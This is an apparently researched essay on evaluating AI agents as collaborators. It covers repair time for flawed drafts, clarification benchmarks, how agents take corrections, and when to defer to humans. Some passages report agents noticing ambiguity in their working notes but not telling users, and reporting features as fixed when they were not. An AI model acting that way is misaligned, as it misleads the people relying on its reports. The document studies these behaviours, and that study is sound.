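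A polished failure can be worse than an obvious one. A recipient can dismiss an empty folder in a few seconds, but a plausible report with one wrong setting takes far longer to check, and the reader has less reason to check it. An agent that gets better at presentation but not at research could therefore become less useful.

A draft can also keep a person working on a bad approach. Kirgis and colleagues saw agents get stuck like this. The personas agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours and never looked for a better one, although it had about 110 hours left. When AI reviewers criticised the papers, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.

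A person who takes over such a project inherits working code for the chosen approach and nothing for the alternatives, so continuing may look quicker than it is. Suppose the inherited approach needs three more days and will probably fail, while a better one would take four days from scratch. The person may choose the first because it looks shorter, but if it fails, the whole job takes seven days. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test whether people make this mistake, and their reviewers were unusually well placed to avoid it because they had already answered the questions themselves. Someone new to a problem would have less to compare the draft with.

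### Partial credit, rubrics and repair time

The table compares several scores from METR's study for the same code, with the 15 reviewed attempts grouped by whether they passed the tests. The rubric row gives the average share of METR's five review criteria that an attempt met. The last row again assumes that each task would take 78 minutes by hand.

| Score | Passed the tests (4 attempts) | Failed the tests (11 attempts) |
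|---|---|---|
| Tests, pass or fail | 100% | 0% |
| Mergeable as delivered | 0% | 0% |
| Rubric | 35% | 17% |
| Repair time | 26 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Share of the work saved, before overhead | 67% | 39% |

The simplest form of partial credit is the share of tests that an attempt passes. It requires no extra testing and at least distinguishes an attempt that almost passes from an empty file. But the number of failed tests is a poor guide to how much work the repair would take. On one METR issue with 26 tests, an agent that failed only one might have made a typing error or chosen an algorithm that could never handle that case. This score also misses anything the tests don't cover, such as the documentation.

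Rubrics can cover documentation, readability and anything else a colleague would care about, but the share of criteria met can misstate how much work an attempt saves. In METR's data, attempts that met about a third of the criteria saved about two thirds of the work, because many of the faults were quick to fix. Epoch's 65% could easily overstate the savings. Hong and colleagues warn that it doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, since the models may be meeting the easier items. An experiment with a flawed design might meet most of its criteria and still need redoing from the beginning.

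Reporting the items separately is more informative than averaging them. The personas paper got 3 out of 4 for originality but only 1 out of 4 for clarity, which gives a researcher some idea of what to keep. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes something similar for the whole field. It splits AI research into more than 60 tasks and rates how far AI has automated each one on a scale from 0 to 5.

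Detailed grading takes a lot of experts' time, and using AI graders instead introduces its own errors. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that chose its own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated them as favorable or borderline for a workshop, but nobody had calibrated those ratings against human decisions. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agent's own AI reviewer raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts but mostly gave a "Weak Reject", which was too generous. Another AI tool recommended accepting early drafts. Since both papers reviewed in that study deserved rejection, it can't show whether the stricter AI reviewers would have recognized a good one.

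Repair time is the best score for assisted work because, like uplift, it is measured in human time. A failed draft earns credit if it is useful, and a passing draft loses credit for any work it still needs. The score can also be negative, when repairing the draft takes longer than doing the task from scratch. It works equally well when the person repairs the work by giving the agent feedback, as Upwork's experts did, because the tester can count the minutes the person spends until the work is acceptable.

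But testers have to measure these minutes directly. Estimates like METR's leave out wrong turns, and someone who reads a draft beside the correct answer will find the draft's faults unusually fast. A better test would randomly give some people the agent's draft and others only the task, time both groups, and have independent experts check the final work for errors. The measured time would then include reading, diagnosis and any days lost to a bad approach. Repair time would still depend on who did the repairs, so the participants would need to resemble the agent's real users.

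This design would be practical for tasks as short as METR's. Fifteen tasks of 1.3 hours, each done once with a draft and once without, would take about 40 hours of skilled work, or less if the drafts helped. With week-long tasks, it would take up to 1,200 hours. Repair time is therefore easiest to measure on short tasks, but the agents' most valuable and most damaging failures are likely to be on long ones.

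## Working out what the person wants

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test, contains 500 coding issues. Like METR's tasks, they have to be clear enough for a stranger to solve, so human reviewers removed underspecified issues. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) points out that this fully automated setting requires users to write a complete and correct specification.

People often leave out requirements. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, examined 100 recorded sessions with coding agents and found that 56% of the opening requests omitted requirements that later proved necessary. The researcher who asked an agent in one line whether a paper's result holds up, for example, didn't state a goal or any constraint, such as a limit on computing time. People forget to mention house style even more easily, because their colleagues already know it. Dong, Sampath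 and colleagues (2025), in *From Correctness to Collaboration*, studied 91 files of standing rules that engineers at a large technology company had written for a coding agent. The rules covered topics such as naming, where to put shared components and which existing functions to reuse.

### Inferring, noticing and choosing

An agent given an incomplete request has to infer what the person probably wants and notice where more than one reading is still plausible. It can then choose a reading silently, choose one and say so, or ask the person.

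*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Martell et al., 2026) tested whether agents notice ambiguity in machine learning tasks. One task originally asked the agent to predict the "count" column in bike-sharing data. The researchers renamed that column val_1, added a decoy called val_2 with the same spread of values, and asked the agent to predict "value". On 51 such tasks, five models from early 2026 or before chose the wrong column 39–63% of the time, roughly as often as guessing would. Their code usually ran without trouble, so nothing in the output suggested a problem. The agents told the user about the ambiguity in at most 4% of final answers, even though their working notes sometimes acknowledged it.

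When the agents could ask one question first, they chose the wrong column only 2–24% of the time. But they were bad at judging when to ask. A prompt that encouraged questions led them to ask about clear tasks too, often about style or details they had already been given. A prompt that discouraged questions made GPT-5.4 stop asking on tasks with no stated scoring method. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better on the two-column tasks. With the prompt that discouraged questions, it asked on 94% of the ambiguous ones and none of the clear ones.

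### When a question is worth asking

The value of a question is the expected rework it avoids minus the interruption it causes:

value = (q₀ − q₁) · R − I

Here q₀ is the chance that the agent's assumption is wrong, and q₁ is the chance that it is still wrong after the person answers the agent's question. R is the time they would lose to a wrong assumption, and I is the time the question takes from them.

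Suppose an agent can't tell whether to count training examples before or after filtering. It has a 30% chance of guessing wrong, and a wrong guess would waste 60 minutes of the researcher's time. Asking lowers the chance to 5% and takes the researcher five minutes, including the time to get back to other work. So asking saves an average of 0.25 × 60 − 5 = 10 minutes. If the agent had only a 5% chance of guessing wrong to begin with, even a perfect answer would save an average of three minutes, so asking would waste two minutes on average.

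Stating the assumption can be better than asking or assuming silently. Suppose a note at the top of the result takes half a minute to read and lets the researcher correct a wrong guess in 15 minutes instead of 60. The expected time lost is then 5 minutes, compared with 8 for asking and 18 for assuming silently. But if the guess determines a two-day training run, the researcher may see the note too late to save any time, and asking is best.

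*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version of this rule, in which the agent asks only if the expected improvement in its final decision outweighs the burden on the user. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) also allows for the user correcting the agent after it acts. When corrections took little effort, asking often had no advantage by its method's estimate. On household planning tasks, the method satisfied 56–59% of a simulated user's preferences while asking about a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask them, which satisfied 44%.

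The quantities in the formula are hard to estimate. How much an interruption burdens someone depends on the question as well as the person, so *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) adds a penalty for questions that are hard to read or that the agent could have avoided.

How much rework a question saves also depends on when the answer arrives. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents missing information at fixed points in their work. On one set of tasks with a missing goal, agents that never learned the goal succeeded at least once in three tries 40% of the time. That rose to 78% when they learned it a tenth of the way through and 50% at three tenths, but by seven tenths learning it no longer helped. Supplying missing details about input data helped until about halfway through. These figures come from few tasks, but they suggest that an agent should ask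 about the goal almost immediately. In a separate test, Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question, while GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average.

### ClarEval: how well and how quickly agents ask

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested how well eleven coding agents could get missing information from a user. It started with 750 clear programming problems and used GPT-4o to write three versions of each, each ambiguous in a different way, for a total of 2,250 tasks.

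| Type of ambiguity | Clear request | Ambiguous request |
|---|---|---|
| Missing goal | Add up the even numbers in a list | "Process" the list |
| Missing premises | Find the shortest palindrome that starts with a given string | Find a palindrome using the string |
| Ambiguous terminology | Sort a list by its "id" field | "Organize" the list by "id" |

Three senior engineers reviewed the tasks, and the team discarded or rewrote about 12% of them. A script plays the user, giving a missing detail when the agent's question matches a keyword and otherwise telling the agent to follow standard practice. The conversation ends when the agent writes code or after five turns. The agents' instructions were to ask about anything unclear and not to guess, so the test provides little evidence of whether they would ask unprompted.

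Recall is the share of missing details that the agent obtains. Average Turns to Clarify (ATC) is the average turn in which it obtains them, so lower is better. ATC ignores details the agent never obtains, which means that an agent can ask one easy question, stop, and get a perfect ATC of 1. Efficiency-Adjusted Recall (EAR) corrects for this by combining completeness and speed:

EAR = (1/N) · Σ 1/log₂(turn + 1)

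N is the number of missing details, and the sum runs over those the agent gets. A detail is worth 1 if the agent gets it in the first turn, 0.63 in the second, 0.5 in the third, and 0 if the agent never gets it. Suppose four details are missing, and the agent gets two in the first turn and one in the third, but never gets the fourth. Its ATC is (1 + 1 + 3)/3, or about 1.67, and its EAR is (1 + 1 + 0.5)/4, or about 0.63.

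The table shows six of the eleven agents. The published EAR figures are approximate. They match the result of applying the discount to each agent's average turn instead of to each detail.

| Agent | Recall | ATC | EAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5-Coder | 95% | 1.49 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93% | 1.90 | 0.61 |
| CodeX-GPT5 | 75% | 1.68 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 64% | 1.65 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64% | 2.40 | 0.37 |
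| Aider-GPT5 | 40% | 1.58 | 0.29 |

The two Qwen models obtained the same share of details, but Qwen2.5-Coder needed many more turns. When asked to "organize" a list, Qwen2.5-Coder took three turns to reach the sorting order, while GPT5-Coder immediately asked whether "organize" meant sort and in which direction.

Li, Wu and Chang conclude that agents that code well often communicate poorly, but their results only partly support this, since GPT5-Coder has the highest EAR. Better evidence comes from the three agents built on GPT-5, whose recall ranged from 40% to 95%. This spread suggests that the scaffold or model version can matter as much as basic coding ability.

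ATC and EAR also don't penalize long lists of questions. Ten questions in one message count as one turn, although the user has to read and answer all ten.

To show that the missing details mattered, the researchers compared the code GPT-4o wrote with and without them. The code passed the tests on 89% of clarified tasks and 9% of ambiguous ones. Vague wording caused the most failures. This gap is probably much larger than in ordinary work, because nobody could reliably write the right function after being told only to "process" a list.

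### Coding agents with and without someone to ask

An earlier experiment on whole codebases is now mainly of historical interest because its models are old. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave agents issues from SWE-bench Verified in three forms: the full text, a vague summary, and the same summary with a simulated user (a model playing the human) who had the full text. Letting agents ask the simulated user questions raised success rates by up to 74% over the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of its performance on the full issues, but only when the prompt required it to ask questions. It usually explored the code first and then asked roughly four questions per issue. Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six, including some that the code could have answered, but never asked any questions when asking was optional.

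*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that uses much larger jobs. It contains 100 software projects built from real Upwork jobs that each paid at least $4,000. Several of the researchers work for Upwork. The agent can question a simulated client before it starts, but must then finish the project alone.

GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the projects from the initial request alone, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when it had all the requirements from the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking questions closed a little over half of the gap caused by missing information. The figures without questions are probably too low, since some of the missing requirements were about how to run the software and format its output. A program that does the right thing but produces the wrong format fails an automated test, but a real client might need only a small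 change.

Agents also misunderstood some of the answers. The researchers quizzed each agent on the requirements in a separate run, so that the quiz couldn't help it write the software. Depending on the model, agents answered incorrectly on 3–6% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained. Their code met 86–91% of the requirements they described correctly, compared with 34–68% of those they got wrong.

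GPT-6 Astra did best of nine models on both the quiz and the projects, completing 67% of the projects. Models with higher quiz scores generally completed more projects. This is some reason to expect strong coders to be good at clarifying requests too, but part of the correlation arises because an agent that misunderstands the client will usually build the wrong thing.

### What context and memory can settle

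Better models might make most of these questions unnecessary by working out the user's intent from the project and past sessions. Liu and colleagues found that 52% of the useful requirements that users added later could have come from the project.

They also built a test of this ability, called TiGanEval, from 64 software and research tasks. In one task, a user whose checkout keeps timing out asks for a feature that retries the payment. The logs show that the first payment usually went through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The user doesn't know this, so the agent has to find it in the logs rather than by asking.

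Eight leading models succeeded on 61–83% of the tasks when every requirement was written down. When the instructions were partial, their success rates on the first submission fell by 53 to 67 points, to between 3% and 28%. They did worse on research tasks, where missing a requirement, such as an experimental control or a budget, doesn't cause an error when the code runs. Scores with full instructions also predicted scores with partial ones poorly. GLM-5.3 Flash scored slightly higher than Kimi K3 with full instructions (78% to 75%) but succeeded half as often with partial ones (11% to 22%).

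Since all the missing requirements were discoverable, better models should be able to close much of this gap. Memory should help with house style in particular, so that a person has to explain a naming rule only once. But an old preference may not fit a new job. Engineers who want thorough tests in a production system may not want them in a prototype they will throw away next week.

Some facts about what a person wants are only in their head. Dong, Hu and colleagues give the example of a request to book a flight to London that doesn't include the traveler's budget or how they feel about layovers. Past bookings might suggest an answer, but not if this trip is different. More reasoning doesn't supply the missing facts, and it may make an agent less likely to ask for them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased.

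In other cases the person hasn't decided yet. A researcher who asks for a faster model may not have thought about how much accuracy to give up. If the agent asks for an exact figure, the researcher might just make one up. The agent could instead run two quick versions, one 20% faster with almost no loss of accuracy and one twice as fast with a noticeable loss, and let the researcher choose.

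## Taking corrections in the middle of a task

An agent can understand a request and still go wrong an hour into the work. If its code crashes, the agent gets an error message and can try something else, but if the code runs and does the wrong thing, someone has to notice and tell the agent.

Autonomous tests reward agents for recovering from crashes and dead ends, but they never check how an agent responds to a correction.

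An agent's way of recovering from errors can work well when it is alone but cause problems when it works with a person. An agent working alone can respond to a crash by rewriting the whole file, and loses nothing if the new version passes the tests. But a person who had already read the old file would have to read the new one from the beginning.

### What a correction involves

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to compare a standard training method with a new one at three data sizes. The agent trains six models but plots their error on the training examples instead of the held-out test examples. The researcher writes, "That's the training split. Use the test split."

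The agent first has to stop. If it has already started a larger experiment based on the plot, every further minute of that experiment may be wasted.

Next the agent has to work out what the correction affects. The error figures, the plot and the written conclusion depend on the split, but the six trained models probably don't. But if the agent had used those error figures to choose the models' learning rates, it would have to choose the rates again and retrain the models. The correction could therefore take two minutes or a full day, and the agent has to check its own code to find out which.

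After a correction, the agent has to revise everything affected and keep the rest, even when the alternatives are equally good. If a researcher corrects the test split and the agent also retrains the models with new random starting values, the researcher can't tell which of the two changed the plot.

Finally, the agent should remember the correction. When the researcher asks for a fourth data size next week, the agent should compute the new point on the test split without another reminder.

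### A formula for steerability

Wang and colleagues express steerability, an agent's response to human control, as a formula:

S = E[sim(τ′, τ*)]

Here τ′ is the sequence of actions the agent takes after an intervention, and τ* is a reference sequence that makes the change the person intended. The function sim scores how similar the two sequences are, and E is the average over many interventions at different points in the work.

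They define "control points" as the places where people intervene, such as a choice between two approaches or a request for confirmation. A second measure compares the agent's control points with those an expert would have offered. In the example, if the agent had shown its first error figure before continuing, the researcher could have caught the mistake five models earlier.

Wang and colleagues do not specify how to score similarity. One simple option is to divide the number of steps the two paths share by the number of distinct steps across both. Suppose the reference path has four steps: load the saved models, measure their error on the test split, redraw the plot and correct the written conclusion. An agent that does the first three but doesn't correct the conclusion scores 3/4, or 0.75. An agent that retrains all six models instead of loading them, but does everything else correctly,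 scores 3/5, or 0.6.

The forgetful agent gets the higher score, although it leaves a false conclusion for the researcher to find and the other agent only wastes computing time. A better similarity function would weight each step by its consequences, but those consequences depend on what the person plans to do with the result.

Reference paths are also hard to obtain. Someone has to work out what the agent should have done from the point where the person stepped in, and each agent will have reached a different point. An agent that used the test split from the start can't be scored on this correction. There may also be several good ways to make the same change, so a low score could just mean the agent chose a different one. People also have to supply the interventions, and Wang and colleagues note that open-source research tools don't provide them at scale.

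A tester could avoid some of these problems by giving every agent the same flawed, half-finished project and the same correction. The tester would then need only one set of reference paths per correction. But the agents would be repairing someone else's work, which may be easier or harder than revising their own.

### How often people correct agents

Records of real work show how common corrections are. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents for *SWE-chat*. The developers had installed Entire, a tool that logs each session and links it to the code they commit (save to the project).

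In sessions with Claude Code, developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is one request and the agent's response to it. They pushed back after the agent had finished in another 45.7%. Baumann and colleagues sort this pushback into three types:

| Type | What the developer does | Example from the sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Supplies missing information or redirects the work | Points out a data field that the agent overlooked |
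| Rejection | Refuses or undoes the work | Reverts the agent's committed code and asks for a completely different approach |
| Failure report | Says that the result doesn't work | Sends a screenshot of a feature that the agent had reported as fixed |

Developers often interrupted an agent when it had just finished its plan and was preparing to carry it out, which is a good time for a correction because there is no code to undo yet. This step was the agent's last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns, though it makes up only 0.1% of agents' actions overall. Other interruptions stopped an agent that was already doing the wrong thing. One developer asked for a change to a README file, a project's introductory document, and the agent began running installation commands. The developer stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

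Some agents did not find the problem even after several corrections. In one session, the agent kept adjusting the wrong animation setting without checking its assumption about which setting mattered.

Developers interrupted or pushed back in half of all turns, but agents didn't necessarily make mistakes that often. The "correction" category includes developers who changed their minds, as in "actually, let's do X instead". The labels also came from a language model, which agreed with human labels on whether a message was pushback only 79% of the time in a check of 100 messages. On the other hand, the data omits sessions in which developers gave up and committed nothing, which are probably among the worst.

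Pushback stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, even though models improved. One plausible reason is that people give better agents harder work, so an agent that needs fewer corrections on any given task could still receive as many per turn as its predecessor. The dataset isn't enough to confirm this, because its mix of developers and projects changed as it grew.

### How much of the code survives

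Baumann and colleagues also found that 59.4% of the lines agents wrote ended up in a commit. Developers deleted about 30%, and the agent or the developer rewrote most of the rest. Deleted code seldom came back in another form. In a manual check of 100 deletions, 92 left no trace in the committed code.

The surviving share was only 44.3% in the first release of the data in April. It is unclear how much of the increase since then came from better agents, because the number of projects more than tripled between the two releases and the share of Claude Code sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

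A high survival rate can also mean that people checked less. When agents wrote nearly all the committed code, 65% of their lines survived, compared with 56% when developers wrote part of it themselves. But the mostly agent-written code introduced about three times as many security weaknesses per line, according to an automated scanner. Some deleted code is also useful, such as a short script that is no longer needed once it has found a bug.

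As with any draft, the person's time matters more than the number of discarded lines.

### How scientists follow up

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), OpenAI's study of academic scientists, covers a wider range of work. It analyzes over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists who used ChatGPT through a plan for researchers. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request required more scientific expertise.

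智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives follow-up rates of 38% for writing and 34% for research software. In a survey of 251 of the scientists, the most commonly reported difficulty was the time needed to check and correct output, which 45.4% named.

AI can be helpful even when people follow up often. The scientists followed up on a third of their requests for research software, yet they estimated that this work would have taken them 2.83 times as long without AI, the largest gain for any activity. These estimates may be inaccurate, because people often misjudge their own productivity.

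The follow-up rate can't be compared directly with the rate of pushback in SWE-chat, because a scientist may follow up only to ask what a term means, or may fix a bad paragraph by hand without sending another message. 许 (2026) reports in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* that OpenAI classified the messages automatically to protect privacy, so nobody could read them to check the labels. The article also notes that the participants had signed up for the plan, so they were already interested in using AI.

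### Replaying real sessions

Usage records can't show whether one agent needs less correction than another, because people give different agents different work. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by turning recorded sessions into repeatable tests. It has 109 tasks, drawn from 11,260 sessions in four collections, including an early release of SWE-chat.

Fixed rules first removed sessions that had too little conversation or code, or in which the person had written most of the final change. A language model then rejected work that depended on something outside the project, such as a private password or a live service. For each remaining session, an agent restored the project to its original state, wrote tests and prepared instructions for a simulated user. Fewer than 1% of the sessions were kept, so the tasks overrepresent public projects with clear goals and results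 that a computer can check.

The simulated user is told what the original user wanted and what prompted each of their messages. After each of the agent's turns, it reads a summary of the work and either stays silent or sends a message. If the original user complained about a missing feature, the simulated user complains only if the new agent also omits it. Four people compared simulated conversations with real ones and mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

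A model scores the finished code against a fixed list of weighted goals, and the run passes if the score is at least 0.85. Wu and colleagues measure the user's effort separately:

User Correction = number of corrections + 0.2 × number of nudges

A correction, such as "You used the training split", adds 1, and a nudge, such as "Are you sure these are test errors?", adds 0.2. New requests and ordinary questions add nothing. The table gives the average results for seven models that each attempted every task twice.

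| Model | Success rate | User Correction per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 |

The most successful model needed the fewest corrections and the least successful needed the most. Across all seven models, the correlation between success and correction was −0.92, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. This supports using autonomous scores as a rough guide, since strong agents seem to need less supervision on the same work. But the pattern depends heavily on the models at the two ends. Among the four with success rates between 52% and 58%, the more successful ones needed slightly more correction.

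The differences in effort are also fairly small. If each point of User Correction takes a person five minutes, MiniMax-2.7 requires about four more minutes of the person's time per task than Claude Opus 4.8. The person probably loses more time than that to its lower success rate. The measure counts all corrections equally, though, and one might take ten seconds to write while another takes half an hour of investigation.

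A low User Correction score mostly shows that an agent makes few mistakes. The agent could still handle each correction badly, perhaps by breaking something that already worked. The success rate reflects some of this damage but doesn't separate it from other causes of failure.

The simulated user also can't interrupt the agent mid-turn, so SWE-Together doesn't test whether an agent stops promptly or copes with being stopped halfway through an edit.

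### When instructions arrive in pieces

A correction gives an agent new information after it has committed to an answer, and language models are known to handle this poorly. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces and revealed one piece per turn. Performance fell by an average of 39% across six kinds of task, compared with giving the model everything at once, and it fell for all 15 models they tested.

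*Geometry of Divergence* (2026) summarizes the finding that the models tended to guess at missing details, attempt a full answer too early, and then rely too much on those early attempts. For example, a model that assumes in its first reply that a price includes tax may keep using that figure after the user explains that it doesn't.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) tested this explanation by removing the model's earlier replies from the conversation, leaving only the user's messages. Performance on math problems partly recovered. In some of the failures, the model had invented a detail early on and carried it through several turns to the final answer. In another failure, faulty reasoning led the model to declare a problem impossible.

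Research from 2026 indicates that the weakness has persisted. In May, *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) reported that even frontier models have it. In September, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a widespread gap in systems that look up documents to answer questions. Systems that did well on complete questions didn't always do well in conversation.

The September study used 750 questions. It separated the effect of rewording a question from the effect of spreading it over several turns by adding an intermediate condition, in which the model receives all the pieces in a single message. Suppose a model answers 80% of the original questions correctly, 75% when the pieces arrive together and 60% when they arrive one at a time. Five points of the loss would then come from the rewording and 15 from the spreading.

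All of these papers appeared before the leading models of late 2026, so they can't show how large the gap is now. The gap may also not be permanent. Chen and colleagues trained small models to answer in conversation as they would if given the full request, and the trained models reached 92% to 100% of their performance on complete instructions. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, reduced the gap without retraining the main model, by having a second component rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions. They argue that the models have the necessary ability but misread what users mean.

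These experiments only partly show how AI handles corrections. The user adds information but never says that an answer is wrong, and a direct "you used the wrong split" may be harder to ignore. Coding agents can also reread their files and rerun their code, and so have a way to notice that an early assumption was false.

### Starting again without losing the correction

If earlier replies are part of the problem, a person can start a new session with a complete set of instructions. In the training example, the researcher loses little by restarting because the six models are saved on disk, and the new session only has to measure their error on the test split. A person loses much more when the useful work exists only in the conversation, such as an hour's discussion of which experiments to run.

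A new session also loses any corrections that nobody wrote down. Wang and colleagues give the example of a developer who tells an agent to record messages with a logging tool instead of printing them, and may have to repeat the instruction the following week. Standard tests can't detect this problem because they treat every task as separate. SWE-bench has 850 tasks from a single project, Django, but an agent carries nothing it learns from one task to the next.

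Many agents now keep notes in text files that they read at the start of each session. A correction saved in these notes, like an old preference, may not fit a new task. For example, "Always use the test split" would be right for the researcher's next plot but not for choosing a learning rate, because a model tuned on the test examples would look better than it is.

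## Knowing when to ask, stop or hand back control

A person can correct an agent only if they notice that something is wrong. The agent often has the evidence first, because it ran the commands and received the error messages. It can then ask a question, stop, or return the task with an account of the problem. These are all forms of deferral, which means passing a decision or task to a person instead of completing it.

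### Pass/fail tests reward guessing

In an autonomous test, guessing always scores higher on average than stopping. Even an attempt with a 5% chance of success gets an average of 0.05 points, while stopping gets zero.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that when a test marks answers only right or wrong and gives no credit for "I don't know", a test-taker's best guess has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular tests the paper lists, including SWE-bench, give no credit for "I don't know".

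Adding a cost for wrong answers changes the best policy. If a right answer earns 1 point, stopping earns 0 and a wrong answer loses w points, an attempt with chance p of success earns p − (1 − p)w on average. That is above zero only when

p > w/(1 + w)

With a penalty of 1 point, an agent should attempt only the tasks it has more than a 50% chance of solving. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

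For example, an agent might have a 95% chance of solving each of 60 tasks and a 30% chance of solving each of 40 harder ones. If it attempts everything, it gets 69 right and 31 wrong on average. If it hands back the 40 harder tasks, it gets 57 right and 3 wrong. Under pass/fail scoring, attempting everything scores higher, 69 to 57. If each wrong answer subtracts 3 points, attempting everything scores −24 and handing back the harder tasks scores 48.

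*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes adding penalties for wrong answers to the main tests, including SWE-bench, and stating the confidence threshold for answering in the instructions. One model can then adjust to each threshold and perform best at all of them, whereas a hidden penalty would favor a cautious model at some values and a bold one at others. The paper concedes that a penalty reflecting real harm is impractical because the harm depends on the problem and the user.

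Penalties for wrong answers also treat every stop alike. In CORE-Bench, agents rerun the code of published papers and are scored pass or fail. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) sorted 56 failed runs by cause. In 18 of them the agent reported or computed the wrong quantity, and in seven it gave up without an answer. All 25 scored zero, although a researcher would much rather have no number than a wrong one. A penalty would separate these two groups, but it would still give an agent that stops with a precise diagnosis the same score as one that stops with nothing.

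### When handing over is the better choice

The simplest theory of when to stop is the reject option, which Chow studied in 1970. An error carries a penalty of 1, and each refusal to answer carries a fixed penalty c. The system should refuse whenever its chance of being wrong is greater than c.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply this to an agent that can either act or hand the decision to a person. The agent should act only if its chance of being right is above

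1 − (cost of handing over)/(cost of an error)

If a handover takes 30 minutes of a researcher's time and an error wastes ten hours, an agent should make the decision itself only if it is more than 95% sure (1 − 0.5/10). An agent that is 90% sure should hand the decision over.

The reject option doesn't account for how good the person is at the task. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and passes uncertain cases to a doctor. The model is often wrong about a type of melanoma that lacks pigment, so under Chow's rule it should pass those cases on. But if the doctor is even worse at recognizing this type, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. The paper calls its alternative "learning to defer" because the system learns the person's strengths as well as the model's weaknesses.

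Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the loss of the whole team as one quantity. With a separate cost for asking, it is:

L(h, r) = E[(1 − r(x)) · ℓ(h(x), y) + r(x) · (ℓ(m, y) + c(x))]

Here x is a case and y is its right answer. The model answers h(x) and the person answers m. The deferral rule r(x) is 1 if the person decides and 0 if the model does. ℓ is the loss from an answer, c(x) is the penalty for asking, and E is the average over cases.

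The best deferral rule follows directly. For any one case, r(x) is either 0 or 1, so only one of the two terms counts. Choosing the smaller expected term for every case gives the smallest total, which means that the system should defer when

E[ℓ(m, y) | x] + c(x) < E[ℓ(h(x), y) | x]

The system should hand a case to the person when the person's expected loss plus the penalty for asking is below the model's expected loss. If every error counts as a loss of 1, each expected loss equals the chance of error. Madras and colleagues prove that the reject option is the special case in which the person's loss is constant, as it would be if the person were always right.

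### A less accurate model can make a better team

Suppose a researcher at a lab wants to know why each of 100 training runs failed. Half failed because of quirks in the lab's setup, which the researcher usually recognizes, and half because of numerical problems, which the researcher often misdiagnoses. The lab can use either an all-round model or a specialist that is very good at numerical problems and poor at everything else.

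| | Setup failures (50) | Numerical failures (50) | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 95% | 60% | 77.5% | |
| All-round model | 85% | 75% | 80% | 85% |
| Specialist model | 55% | 90% | 72.5% | 92.5% |

In the last column, asking carries no penalty and each model hands over the setup failures, following the rule above. The specialist is less accurate than the all-round model, but its errors are mostly on work the researcher does well. The specialist and the researcher do better together than either does alone, a result called complementarity.

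The specialist's advantage depends on how bad a handover is compared with an error. Once a handover is more than a tenth as bad as an error, the all-round model should keep every case, and it makes 20 errors. The specialist still needs to hand over 50 cases, and its team makes 7.5 errors on average. The two options are equal when a handover is a quarter as bad as an error, and the all-round model is better when a handover is worse than that. An autonomous test is the extreme case because nobody is available to take a handover, so the all-round model comes first.

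The example also assumes that both models can distinguish a setup failure from a numerical one. If the specialist handed over 50 cases at random, its team would get only 75% right, less than the researcher would get alone.

### Training needs data on human errors

Training a model directly on the team loss is hard. Training makes many small adjustments, but most of them change no decisions, so the number of errors stays the same and can't be used to choose the next adjustment. Researchers therefore use a surrogate loss, a smooth function that is easier to minimize and should lead to the same decisions.

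Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the model's list of possible answers and train it with this loss on each example:

−log P(y) − 1[m = y] · log P(defer)

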